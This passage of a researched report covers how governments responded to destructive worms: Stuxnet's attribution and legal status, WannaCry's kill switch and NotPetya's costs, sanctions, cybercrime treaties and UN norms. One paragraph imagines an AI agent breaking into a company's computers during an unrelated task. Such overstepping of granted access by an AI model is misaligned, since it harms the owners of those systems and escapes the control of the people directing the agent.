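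The worm's developers reportedly made that version more infectious because the earlier one was spreading too slowly. If so, the escape was a foreseeable side effect of trying to reach the target. Symantec also thought the attackers might have considered infections outside the target necessary.

### Private analysts and a government response team

VirusBlokAda, the Belarusian company, reported the worm on 17 June 2010. Microsoft published a warning about the shortcut flaw on 16 July and a patch on 2 August. The worm's drivers, which hid it and started it with the computer, carried digital signatures that made them look like a legitimate company's software. The attackers had stolen the signing keys from two Taiwanese firms. Verisign, which vouched for the firms' signatures, cancelled the first firm's certificate on 16 July and the second's on 22 July. On 6 August Symantec reported that Stuxnet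 could change the code on industrial controllers and hide the changes.

ICS-CERT, a response team for industrial control systems at the Department of Homeland Security, handled the American government's part in this. In a 23 July update to *USB Malware Targeting Siemens Control Software* (2010), the team credited VirusBlokAda with discovering the worm. In another advisory, it referred readers to Symantec's research and noted that nobody had independently verified it. The team later published instructions for detecting and removing the worm. Its *2010 Year in Review* (2011) recommended Symantec's dossier for a full analysis.

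Ralph Langner, a German control-system specialist who was also analysing the worm, thought the team's work was poor. He complained in *Stuxnet logbook, Oct 15 2010, 1100 hours MESZ* (2010) that three months of official analysis had shown little more than that the worm might be able to change how controllers behaved. The team had tested Stuxnet without a controller attached, so the sabotage code had nothing to act on. Langner accused response teams of trying to "avoid frank talk without saying something provably incorrect".

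If the *New York Times* was right, one part of the American government was telling companies how to remove a worm that another part had helped to make. The Department of Homeland Security had also worked with Siemens in 2008 to find flaws in the control software that Stuxnet targeted. There is no public evidence that ICS-CERT's staff knew where Stuxnet came from. Their advisories may have been cautious because they were deliberately holding back, or because a small team did not want to publish unchecked claims. Their review of the year mentioned the speculation about who had made the worm and said only that the department's job was to reduce the risk.

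The advice was useful to plant operators regardless of who had written the worm. But response teams had relied since 1988 on people trusting fixes from strangers, and Iranian officials did not trust this one. They warned against using Siemens's removal tool because they suspected it would update Stuxnet instead of deleting it, and Iran built its own tools. One official had expected the clean-up to take one or two months, but said that three new versions had appeared since it began. A victim that suspects a foreign government of the attack has good reason to distrust an outside fix, even a sound one.

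### What governments said

Iranian officials often talked about the worm but did not name a specific culprit. *The Stuxnet Computer Worm*, a report the Congressional Research Service wrote for the American Congress in December 2010, collected their statements. On 25 September Mahmoud Liaii, an official at the industry ministry, said the worm had infected 30,000 industrial computers and was part of an "electronic war" against Iran. Four days later the head of the nuclear agency blamed "enemies", and on 5 October a foreign ministry spokesman blamed the West. The communications minister said foreign experts visiting industrial sites had introduced some of the infections. On 29 November President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that unnamed perpetrators had caused "minor problems with some of our centrifuges".

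The Congressional Research Service does not mention any Iranian complaint to a UN body. For later years, the evidence comes from a collection of governments' legal positions kept by the CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia. One position in CCDCOE's *Use of force* states that, as far as is generally understood, no state has claimed that a cyberattack broke the ban on using force. Iran's silence at the UN is therefore inferred from an absence of records. Iran may have sent a letter or made a speech that neither source recorded, or complained on other legal grounds. According to the Middle East Institute, Iran first published a formal position on international law in cyberspace in July 2020, a decade after the worm's discovery.

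Russia came closest to making a formal demand. On 26 January 2011, its ambassador to NATO, Dmitry Rogozin, urged the alliance to help find out who had released Stuxnet (Associated Press, 2011). He warned of a "new Chernobyl" at Bushehr, the nuclear power station Russia was helping Iran build. Ynetnews quotes him as insisting on an investigation through the NATO-Russia Council, where Russia met the alliance's 28 members every month.

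Rogozin's facts were shaky. The Hindu's *Stuxnet could have created Chernobyls* reports his claim that the worm made centrifuges at Bushehr spin out of control, but Bushehr is a reactor and the centrifuges were at Natanz. A retired chemist quoted in Tablet's *Stuxnet is the bomb* pointed out that enriching uranium in centrifuges involves no nuclear reactions, so an accident there could endanger only the people nearby. Russia's contractor had confirmed in October that the worm had reached computers at Bushehr but caused no damage. Rogozin's point about worms and reactors was still reasonable, and Russian engineers were working at the site. But he accused no one, and there is no sign that the council ever investigated.

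The other affected countries left even less of a record. The Congressional Research Service lists Indonesia, India, Pakistan, Germany and China among them and records no protest from any. It also found too little public information to judge how much damage they suffered. Udo Helmbrecht, the head of the EU's agency ENISA, called the worm a "paradigm shift" and compared its use to a first strike, but did not say who was responsible. *Stuxnet decoded* (June 2012) observed that few governments, if any, had treated Stuxnet as an act of war.

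Neither the United States nor Israel has openly admitted making the worm, and the hints that have emerged committed neither government to anything. In May 2011 Gary Samore, the White House official responsible for arms control, said he was glad that Iran was having trouble with its centrifuges and that the United States and its allies were doing all they could to complicate matters. A film shown at the retirement party of Israel's military chief reportedly counted Stuxnet among his successes. *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear* (Fountain, 2026) reported the discovery of another program, which corrupted calculations and probably targeted the same nuclear programme.

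### Force, armed attack or a breach of sovereignty

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, with an exception for self-defence against an "armed attack". Most international lawyers think only the more serious uses of force count as armed attacks, so a state can suffer illegal force without gaining the right to use force in return. A state can also violate another state's sovereignty, meaning its authority over its own territory, without using force.

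The best-known attempt to apply these rules to computers is the Tallinn Manual, which a group of legal experts published in 2013. The CCDCOE brought the experts together after a major cyber incident in Estonia in 2007 (Jensen, 2018, *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*). The manual gives the experts' opinions and is not binding on any government.

The Tallinn Manual's experts found no well-defined threshold for force in cyberspace, but agreed that, at a minimum, any operation that "caused harm to individuals or damage to objects" was a use of force, as quoted by SecurityWeek. Stuxnet clearly met that test by breaking centrifuges. Michael Schmitt, the manual's lead author, told The Washington Times (2013) that the group was unanimous that Stuxnet was an act of force. The experts disagreed about whether its effects were severe enough to make it an armed attack too.

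Iran's legal options depended on whether Stuxnet was an armed attack or a lesser use of force. If it was an armed attack, Iran could have used necessary and proportionate force in self-defence. Otherwise, it could have taken only countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that a wronged state may use to make another state stop. Arms Control Law's *Stuxnet an “Act of Force” Against Iran* (2013) suggested that Iran could lawfully have made seizures to compensate itself, but that doing so would have been very unwise.

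The attackers might also have had a defence, since some lawyers believe a state may use force against an attack that is about to happen. That defence would have been hard to argue in 2009, when Iran had no nuclear weapon.

Other specialists were less sure how to classify the worm. Fidler (2013) thought many international lawyers would see a deliberate and sustained act, probably by a state, meant to cause physical damage. But he asked whether it might be sabotage, espionage or only a violation of sovereignty. *In Defense of Stuxnet* (Lewis, 2012) objected to calling it cyber war, because sabotage can involve force without being an act of war.

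India and Indonesia had a weaker case than Iran because the worm had entered computers on their territory but had apparently broken nothing. The second Tallinn Manual, published in 2017, covers a wider range of operations than the first. Its experts could not agree whether an operation violates sovereignty if it neither damages equipment nor stops it working.

Lawyers could not settle these questions alone, because customary international law comes from what states do and what they say the law is, and governments had said almost nothing about Stuxnet. Foltz (2012) noted that scholars had also said little about whether it was a use of force. Efrony and Shany's *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018) examined eleven later cyber operations and found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn rules.

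### Why nobody complained

Uncertainty about who made the worm explains some of the silence in 2010. The Congressional Research Service listed six countries that observers thought capable of making it, including Russia and China, and a false accusation would have harmed the government that made it. But uncertainty became a much weaker reason for silence after June 2012, and even before then a government could complain without naming a suspect. Russia did so when it called for an investigation, and Iran could have done the same at the UN.

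Iran also had reasons to hide the damage. A serious complaint would have required describing what happened inside Natanz, and Iran was unwilling to tell its enemies how well the attack had worked. A Good Morning America article argued that secrecy suited both sides, since a government that did not admit to being attacked would face no pressure at home to retaliate. Ahmadinejad's admission in November 2010 partly removed that advantage, though he was vague about the damage.

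The UN was also an unpromising place for Iran to complain. The Security Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, so Iran would have been asking the council to protect a plant it wanted shut down. The United States could veto any resolution there, and Iran had obtained the Siemens equipment secretly, despite an embargo. These obstacles seem to explain Iran's behaviour better than doubt about the culprit does, although no Iranian official is on record as citing them.

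Many governments also wanted Iran's nuclear programme to slow down. That probably kept America's allies quiet, including Germany, whose largest engineering company, Siemens, had made the equipment that the worm attacked. That explanation is less convincing for Indonesia or Pakistan. The lack of damage is probably enough to explain their silence, since some infected office computers gave a government little reason to quarrel with the United States. Outside its target the worm did little besides copy itself, and Siemens reported that 22 customers had removed it in the first four months without harm to their plants.

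The escape did create a risk that these countries did not see at once, because anyone could now obtain and study the worm. The Congressional Research Service noted that its code was freely available online and might help terrorists build something similar. WTOP News' *America 250* (2026) still describes it as a possible blueprint for attackers. But a government could not easily complain to the UN about the risk that others might someday copy the worm.

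Some governments may also have kept quiet to protect their own freedom of action. A state that called Stuxnet illegal would have found it harder to do something similar later, and several countries capable of building such a worm had their own offensive programmes. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because a government with that motive would be unlikely to admit it. Iran's later conduct is consistent with it. *Forecasting Iranian Government Responses to Cyberattacks* attributes to Iran a series of attacks between 2011 and 2013 that flooded American financial institutions with traffic. Whether or not those attacks were revenge for Stuxnet, Iran was developing the ability to retaliate in kind, and a rule against such operations would have restricted Iran too.

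## Worms built on state tools: WannaCry, NotPetya, blame and sanctions

After Stuxnet, the next two worms of comparable importance were WannaCry in May 2017 and NotPetya that June. Both used an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed and then lost. Governments had kept quiet about Stuxnet, but this time the United States and several allies publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, and criminal charges and sanctions followed.

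The exploit, known as EternalBlue, attacked the part of Windows that shares files over a network and required no action from the user. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, reportedly after the NSA warned it about the flaw. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue with other NSA tools. WannaCry began spreading on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June.

GovAI treats this sequence as a natural experiment. Two destructive worms appeared within weeks of the leak, which supports its view that exploits are the main bottleneck. The experiment was confounded, because both worms came from states with plenty of skilled staff. Less skilled hackers had the same exploit and launched no major worm with it, although they had only about three months before patching protected most targets.

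### WannaCry and its kill switch

WannaCry was a worm that carried ransomware, a program that encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them. *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, counted more than 200,000 infected computers in at least 100 countries. American officials later put the number of countries at 150.

The worst known damage was in England's National Health Service, which was not a specific target. HFMA's *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts* reports auditors' findings that the worm affected 81 of the 236 trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and infected 603 other NHS organisations, nearly all family doctors' practices. Five emergency departments had to turn patients away, and NHS England estimated that hospitals and clinics cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS trusts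 were warned about WannaCry cyber attack, NAO report finds* adds that two months before the attack, the NHS's technology body had told trusts to patch their systems, but the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether they had.

WannaCry had a built-in off switch. Before encrypting anything, each copy tried to contact a nonsense web address, and it shut down if a site answered. At first none did, because nobody had registered the address. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who wrote as MalwareTech, describes how he stopped the worm in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017). He noticed the address in a sample of the worm, registered it for £8.50 and pointed it at a sinkhole so that he could follow the outbreak. He did not realise that he had stopped the attack, according to the South African site TechCentral.

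Hutchins relied less on luck than this suggests. Healthcare Innovation's *How One Cybersecurity Expert Worked Out a “Kill Switch”* quotes him as saying that he had not registered the address "on a whim". He said this was fairly standard practice, and he had already registered several thousand others. It was lucky that the worm contained the check at all, and nobody outside the group that wrote the worm knows why they included it. Hutchins has pointed to signs in the code that WannaCry got out slightly earlier than its creators intended, and GovAI suggests that they may have wanted some control over its spread.

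Defenders had to keep WannaCry's address working, whereas they had beaten Conficker's first versions by keeping that worm's addresses out of use. Some internet providers and firewall operators may have blocked WannaCry's address as a precaution, which would have left their users' files exposed. Machines that could not reach the address for other reasons also stayed at risk, so the worm slowed sharply but did not stop everywhere.

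### NotPetya

The attackers hid NotPetya in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used for their taxes. Inside a company's network it spread using EternalBlue and passwords it found on infected machines, so patched computers could still be infected. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid.

Most of the damage was in Ukraine, where the worm disrupted banks, power, airports and the metro, according to *Australia attributes NotPetya malware to Russia*, a statement from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). NotPetya left the country through the internal networks of international companies, rather than using EternalBlue to jump between organisations as WannaCry had. It reached the Danish shipping company Maersk through a single computer in its Ukrainian operation that had M.E.Doc installed. Axios' *White House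 confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) put Maersk's loss at $300 million and reported port closures worldwide. Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs, according to Paganini's *UK Foreign Office Minister blames Russia for NotPetya massive ransomware attack* (2018).

The Heritage Valley hospital group in Pennsylvania lost the use of its surgery, radiology and cardiology systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month. It and two other victims together lost nearly $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*.

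### What the worms cost

GovAI estimates that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, but it has little confidence in the WannaCry figure.

The NotPetya estimate relies mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues. They added up the losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine, which came to $1.8 billion. They then compared firms further down the supply chain with similar firms that the worm had not affected, and found a $7.3 billion drop in revenue. The total of $9.1 billion may be too high, because competitors probably picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out governments and Ukrainian companies. GovAI also made a second estimate from a Ukrainian minister's claim that the worm cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, and got only $2.6 billion for the world. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called figures like the minister's "rather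 arbitrary calculations".

Even WannaCry's cost to the NHS is uncertain. One study put it at £5.9 million, counting only hospitals and specialist clinics, and the Department of Health put it at £92 million. GovAI scaled up from the smaller figure to reach its $1 billion estimate. If the world economy had lost the same share of its output as the NHS lost of its budget, the total would be between $4.4 billion and $68 billion.

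Damage estimates for older worms are even less reliable. Published lists give $65 billion for SoBig, a 2003 worm, and $67 billion for MyDoom, which would make both far costlier than NotPetya. GovAI found no calculations behind any of these figures, and notes that many early estimates came from consultancies that may have had an interest in large numbers. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

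GovAI also argues that worse versions of the 2017 worms could have done about $100 billion of damage. WannaCry could have lacked the kill switch, NotPetya could have spread between networks as WannaCry did, and either could have used a flaw that had no patch yet. It compares four ways of putting a number on this:

| Method | Damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
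| The world loses the same share of GDP as Ukraine reportedly did | $408 billion |
| The world has to replace the same share of its computers as Ukraine reportedly did | $25 billion |
| Scenarios for a similar worm from the insurer Lloyd's | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The third figure contains an arithmetic error, because 100 million computers at $500 each come to $50 billion. The first has a bigger problem, because it assumes that infections doubled every 1.2 hours. At that rate they would have grown only about 57-fold in the seven hours before the kill switch, far too little to go from one machine to 230,000. Either WannaCry started on thousands of machines at once or it spread faster early on and was already slowing. If it was slowing, the estimates in the trillions are too high. GovAI also discounts the high figures, because defenders would have disconnected and patched machines,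 and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when the worm reaches its remaining computers. That leaves $100 billion as a reasonable but rough guess at the scale.

### How governments agreed on whom to blame

The White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017) gives an unusually full account of how officials decided to accuse North Korea. Analysts compared WannaCry's code, the servers behind it and its creators' working habits with those of attacks they had already traced there. Microsoft also traced the worm to groups working for the North Korean government. The United States then showed its analysis to Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan, which joined the accusation. It is unclear how much each of them had checked for itself.

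Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry on 19 December 2017, seven months after the outbreak. He called the attack "careless and reckless" but said he could not share some of the evidence. Asked what the consequences would be, he said the United States had already used nearly every means of pressure it had against the country. The announcement was meant partly to shame North Korea and partly to persuade companies and other governments to stop its hackers.

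On 15 February 2018, Britain accused Russia of releasing NotPetya. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. Ministers then judged from that assessment and "the broader context" that the Kremlin was responsible, a conclusion that was political as well as technical.

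The White House followed within hours with a statement that called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history and promised "international consequences". When Government Executive asked what these would be, an official replied, "We are not going to forecast our moves" (*White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack*, 2018). The Russian embassy in London said that the British accusation was "not backed by any evidence", according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018). The embassy had an obvious interest in saying so, but neither Britain nor the United States had published evidence that an outsider could check.

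### Charges and sanctions

The first sanctions to cite NotPetya came a month later. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections* names five organisations and 19 people, most of them for election interference. The NotPetya part covered the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and six of its officials. The United States had already sanctioned the GRU and four of those officials in December 2016, so only two of the GRU names were new.

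In September 2018 American prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, with conspiracy over WannaCry and other attacks, and the Treasury sanctioned him and Chosun Expo, the front company he allegedly worked for. This time the government published evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* describes shared email accounts, reused code and internet addresses that linked the attacks. In October 2020 a grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, four of them for allegedly developing parts of NotPetya. All seven men are presumed innocent, and a trial is unlikely while North Korea and Russia shelter them.

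The European Union needed a new law before it could act. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2019/797* (2019) lets member states freeze the assets of those behind serious cyberattacks from abroad and bar them from entering, if all the governments agree on the names. They first used it on 30 July 2020, three years after the worms, when they listed Chosun Expo for WannaCry and Unit 74455 for NotPetya. They listed no individuals for either worm, so the travel ban affected nobody. A Russian military unit also seems unlikely to have assets in Europe to freeze.

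The EU sanctioned part of the Russian armed forces without formally holding Russia responsible. Its diplomatic service, the EEAS, wrote in *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks* (2020) that sanctions "should be distinguished from attribution of responsibility to a third state". Each member government decides for itself whether to attribute an attack to a state, according to eucrim's *New Sanctioning Regime against External Cyber-Attacks*. Poli and Sommario (2023) point out that the EU's sanctions law on cyberattacks, unlike its other sanctions laws of this general type, cannot target foreign governments.

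None of these measures included a finding that North Korea or Russia had broken international law. Britain came closest when it complained of Russia's "continued disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty", but three months later its attorney general said that international law contained no specific rule against violating sovereignty by cyber means. The United States charged individuals with crimes under American law. No public record shows any state seeking compensation from either country, and the accusing governments did not propose a new rule on releasing self-spreading code.

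Such a rule would have raised awkward questions about the NSA. When a reporter asked Bossert whether the agency was to blame for WannaCry, he answered, "No, not at all", though he accepted that the government had to protect its tools better. He said the North Koreans had taken a vulnerability and "modified it into a weapon". That understates what leaked, because EternalBlue was already a working exploit.

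### The Digital Geneva Convention

In February 2017, three months before WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention", named after the treaties that protect civilians in war. States would promise not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure. They would also promise to report software flaws to the makers instead of stockpiling them, and to limit the development and spread of cyber weapons. An independent organisation would investigate attacks and publish its evidence, which might have answered the Russian embassy's complaint. After WannaCry, Smith compared the leak to the American military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korea is blamed for global ransomware attack*.

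No government seems to have turned Smith's proposal into a draft treaty. Few said why, so the reasons are partly guesswork. The most obvious is that governments wanted to keep their exploits. Bossert said that the United States disclosed almost 90% of the flaws it found and withheld the rest for national security, a practice the proposal would have ended. Western governments also maintained that existing international law was enough. They distrusted calls for a new treaty because Russia and China had long wanted one, and feared that it would help those governments justify censorship. The proposal was probably also less persuasive because it came from a company whose own product had the flaw, and because it put the new duties on states rather than software makers.

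In April 2018 Microsoft and 33 other companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, in which they promised not to help governments attack civilians or businesses. The accord does not bind any government.

### Whether blame and sanctions changed behaviour

Russia and North Korea both went on hacking. In April 2018, two months after Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya, GRU officers tried to break into the Wi-Fi network of the international chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. In October 2019 the GRU disrupted Georgian web hosts and knocked several broadcasters off the air, according to the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games*. The GRU's attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics is weaker evidence, since it came six days before the British and American statements on NotPetya. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5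 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, a theft that CSIS's *Who Pays?* uses to illustrate the cost of cyberattacks.

However, neither state is known to have released another worm that did comparable damage worldwide. The attack on Georgia was large but aimed at one country, which would make sense if Russia had decided that indiscriminate damage brought too much trouble. The EEAS says sanctions have a "deterrent and dissuasive effect", but offers no evidence.

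Russia and North Korea more likely gave up on such worms because they worked poorly than because of sanctions, since both governments kept up the kinds of hacking they could aim. NotPetya hit Russian businesses, and WannaCry did a lot of damage in China, North Korea's main ally. WannaCry also earned very little, because victims stopped paying once they heard that paying did not unlock their files, while stealing from banks and exchanges pays well. Another such worm would also have needed an exploit as good as EternalBlue.

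## What states agreed to: crime treaties and voluntary UN norms

The Budapest Convention of 2001 is a binding treaty that requires its 82 parties to make releasing a worm a crime. The UN adopted a second such treaty in December 2024, but it is not yet in force. Both treaties require governments to prosecute individuals and to help one another catch them. States have agreed only to voluntary norms on what malicious code governments themselves may write and release.

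### ILOVEYOU and the suspect nobody could charge

On 4 May 2000 an email with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" began spreading from the Philippines, carrying a program disguised as a love letter. When someone opened the attachment, the program overwrote pictures and other files and emailed itself to everyone in the victim's address book. Most accounts call it a worm, although it falls outside the strict definition because it needed someone to open it. The British parliament and many large companies shut down their email systems.

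Investigators soon traced the program to Onel de Guzman, a computing student in Manila. But the Philippines had no law against writing or releasing malicious code when the program was released in May 2000. It passed one in June, but the law did not apply to earlier acts. Prosecutors tried to use a law on credit card fraud, then dropped the case in August. The United States could not easily extradite him either, because extradition treaties normally cover only acts that are crimes in both countries. Twenty years later, de Guzman admitted to a journalist that he had written the program.

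The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, was already drafting the Budapest Convention when ILOVEYOU appeared. It had set up a drafting committee in 1997 and published a full draft on 27 April 2000, a week before the outbreak. The worm helped by giving governments a vivid example of the problem the convention was meant to address. The convention opened for signature eighteen months after the outbreak, and the Philippines joined in 2018.

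### What the treaties require

The Budapest Convention lists acts that every party must make criminal, and four of them cover most of what a worm does:

- illegal access, which means entering a computer without the right to do so
- data interference, which means damaging, deleting or altering data
- system interference, which means seriously hindering a computer from working
- misuse of devices, which includes making or distributing a program designed mainly to commit the other offences.

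Slammer, which carried no payload, would count as system interference because it overloaded the machines and networks it reached. The offence of misusing devices can apply to a worm's author before the worm is released, but only if the author intends it to be used in a crime. The convention exempts authorised testing, so security researchers can write exploits to check their own systems.

The convention does not mention worms, but its committee of member states publishes guidance notes on how the old wording applies to newer methods. A Council of Europe collection includes notes on botnets, new forms of malware and attacks on critical infrastructure.

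Much of the rest of the convention is about evidence. The European Commission has pointed out that investigations of computer crime almost always cross borders, and the records that identify a suspect may stay on a server abroad for only a few days. Each party must therefore have a contact point that answers at any hour. Each party must also be able to order a company to keep data, if another party asks, for at least 60 days while the formal request goes through. Parties must extradite suspects for offences that carry at least a year in prison in both countries, which would have removed the obstacle in de Guzman's case.

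The UN convention repeats the four offences in similar words and adds others, such as online fraud and sharing intimate images without consent. Like the Budapest Convention, it also makes countries help one another collect electronic evidence of crimes committed without a computer. For crimes outside its own list, this duty covers only serious ones, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups fear that governments will use this cooperation against their critics. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, Russia, which proposed the convention, wanted it to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities as well, but the final treaty was about hacking and fraud.

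The hacking offences in both treaties require intent. Morris deliberately broke into other people's machines in 1988, so he would have committed one even though he did not expect the damage. But if an AI agent breaks into a company's computers while doing a task that nobody meant to involve a break-in, prosecutors may find no person with the necessary intent. Under the Budapest Convention, a company can be liable if poor supervision let an employee commit an offence for its benefit, but an employee must still have committed the offence.

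### Who has joined

| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | November 2001 | October 2025 |
| In force | Since July 2004 | Not yet; needs 40 ratifications |
| States that have ratified or acceded | 82 (June 2026) | 3 (July 2026) |
| Signed but not ratified | 2 | 78, including the EU |
| Russia | Never signed | Signed |
| United States | Party | Not among the signatories in July 2026 |

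The figures for the Budapest Convention come from the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Another 13 countries had been invited to join. Russia has long objected to an article that lets police in one country obtain data stored in another without asking that other country's government, if someone with the authority to release the data agrees.

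Even members of the Budapest Convention have been slow to ratify its second protocol, which is meant to speed up the exchange of electronic evidence. In June 2026 the protocol had 48 signatories but only four parties, one short of the five it needed to take effect.

At the opening ceremony in Hanoi, 72 states signed the UN convention against cybercrime, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 81 signatories by 30 July 2026, including the EU (Verdragenbank, *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*). A Russian diplomat put the number at 78 countries on 22 July, according to the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of a meeting on cyber security. That matches the Dutch count if the EU and two later signatures are excluded.

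In October a Russian official claimed that 95 states had signed the UN cybercrime convention, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026). A late rush of signatures is plausible, since signing closes on 31 December 2026. But signing does not bind a state to carry out the treaty. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it by the end of July, and Azerbaijan had narrowed the offences that matter most for worms. It will treat damage to data and most misuse of devices as crimes only where the harm is serious.

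States have also not agreed how to run the convention once it takes effect. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that states failed to settle the rules of procedure at a meeting in January 2026, mainly because they disagreed about the role of civil society groups. Some proposals would restrict references to the situation in particular countries.

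Russia wants to extend the treaty. A foreign ministry official said that talks on an additional protocol would begin in Vienna in January 2027, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026). But Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, says the January meeting will consider whether to negotiate, and sees it as another opportunity for Russia to pursue control over information.

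### Whether the treaties reach a state's own operations

Neither treaty has a general exemption for governments, but both come close to one by limiting the hacking offences to acts done "without right". According to the official explanatory report to the Budapest Convention, these words exclude what officials do under lawful government authority, for example to protect national security. An intelligence agency that writes an exploit in line with its own country's law therefore commits no offence that its government could prosecute there.

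The country under attack can disagree and bring charges, as the United States did against six Russian military intelligence officers, four of them over NotPetya. But it then needs help from the suspects' own government. Both treaties let a government refuse help that would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests, and these grounds would almost certainly cover a request for evidence about its own military hackers.

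The UN convention offers one narrow route to prosecution. A country that refuses to extradite someone only because he is its citizen must, if asked, put the case to its own prosecutors. If Russia ratified the convention and a worm like NotPetya spread again, another party could make such a request, but Russian prosecutors could then decide that there was no case to answer.

The UN convention lets the other party take that decision to the International Court of Justice if negotiation and arbitration fail. But a country can opt out of this provision when it joins, and all three that have ratified so far have done so.

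### From Russia's 1998 resolution to eleven norms

The rules for states themselves come from separate UN talks. Russia started those talks in 1998 with a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. The cybercrime treaty came out of a different committee.

For two decades the main work took place in small groups of government experts, who met behind closed doors and could publish a report only if all of them agreed. Six groups met between 2004 and 2021, and four produced reports. The 2013 report affirmed that international law applies in cyberspace. The 2015 report set out eleven voluntary norms, and the General Assembly endorsed them by consensus. Diplomats refer to them by letter:

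| Norm | What states should do |
|---|---|
| A | Cooperate to make cyberspace more stable and prevent harmful practices |
| B | Consider all relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to say who was responsible |
| C | Not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts |
| D | Exchange information and help each other prosecute criminal and terrorist use |
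| E | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |
| F | Not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, contrary to their obligations under international law |
| G | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| H | Respond to requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack |
| I | Protect supply chains and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools |
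| J | Encourage people to report software flaws and share the remedies |
| K | Not harm other states' response teams or use their own to attack |

If Britain and the United States were right that Russia was behind NotPetya, Russia ignored at least two of these norms within two years of helping to write them. The disruption of Ukrainian power companies and banks falls under norm F, and norm I is meant to prevent acts like tampering with a software update.

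The norms fit the other escapes less well. Norm F covers only intentional damage, so it would not clearly apply to the machines that Stuxnet infected outside Iran or to the port terminals that NotPetya closed in other countries. Norm J encourages the reporting of flaws but does not forbid an agency from keeping one secret, as the NSA did with the flaw behind EternalBlue. The second part of Norm I, on the spread of malicious tools, comes closest to a rule about worms. But states are expected only to try to prevent that spread, and the norm does not single out programs that copy themselves.

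### The norm on response teams

Norm K protects the people who would deal with an outbreak. Under it, states should not conduct or knowingly support activity to "harm the information systems of the authorized emergency response teams" of another state, and they "should not use authorized emergency response teams to engage in malicious international activity".

The two halves of norm K depend on each other. Response teams need access to other people's networks, unpatched flaws and confidential reports, all useful to an attacker. If governments used their teams to attack, rivals would have good reason to target them, and others would stop sending them warnings. Similarly, the laws of war protect medics, who lose that protection if they use it as cover for an attack. However, norm K does not specify whether a response team that attacks others would lose its protection.

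The UN keeps no list of authorised teams, and in practice each government decides which teams count. The 2021 expert group suggested that states set out their teams' status and mandate in a national plan for handling incidents, and distinguish the teams' work from other government functions. Some countries have several teams; Ghana has a national team and four for particular sectors, and plans more. The company and university teams that belong to FIRST may have no protection under the norm unless a government has designated them, even though some of them do much of the work in an outbreak.

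Incident response and offensive work are also difficult to keep apart when one agency does both. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which coordinates responses to major attacks, belongs to GCHQ, an intelligence agency that also takes part in offensive operations. This does not break the norm, but a rival government might reasonably wonder how separate the response team is from the attackers. Costa Rica raised the general issue in a debate on the norms on 21 July 2026. According to the UN transcript, its delegate wanted states to recognise response teams as trusted technical bodies, distinct from offensive, intelligence and police work.

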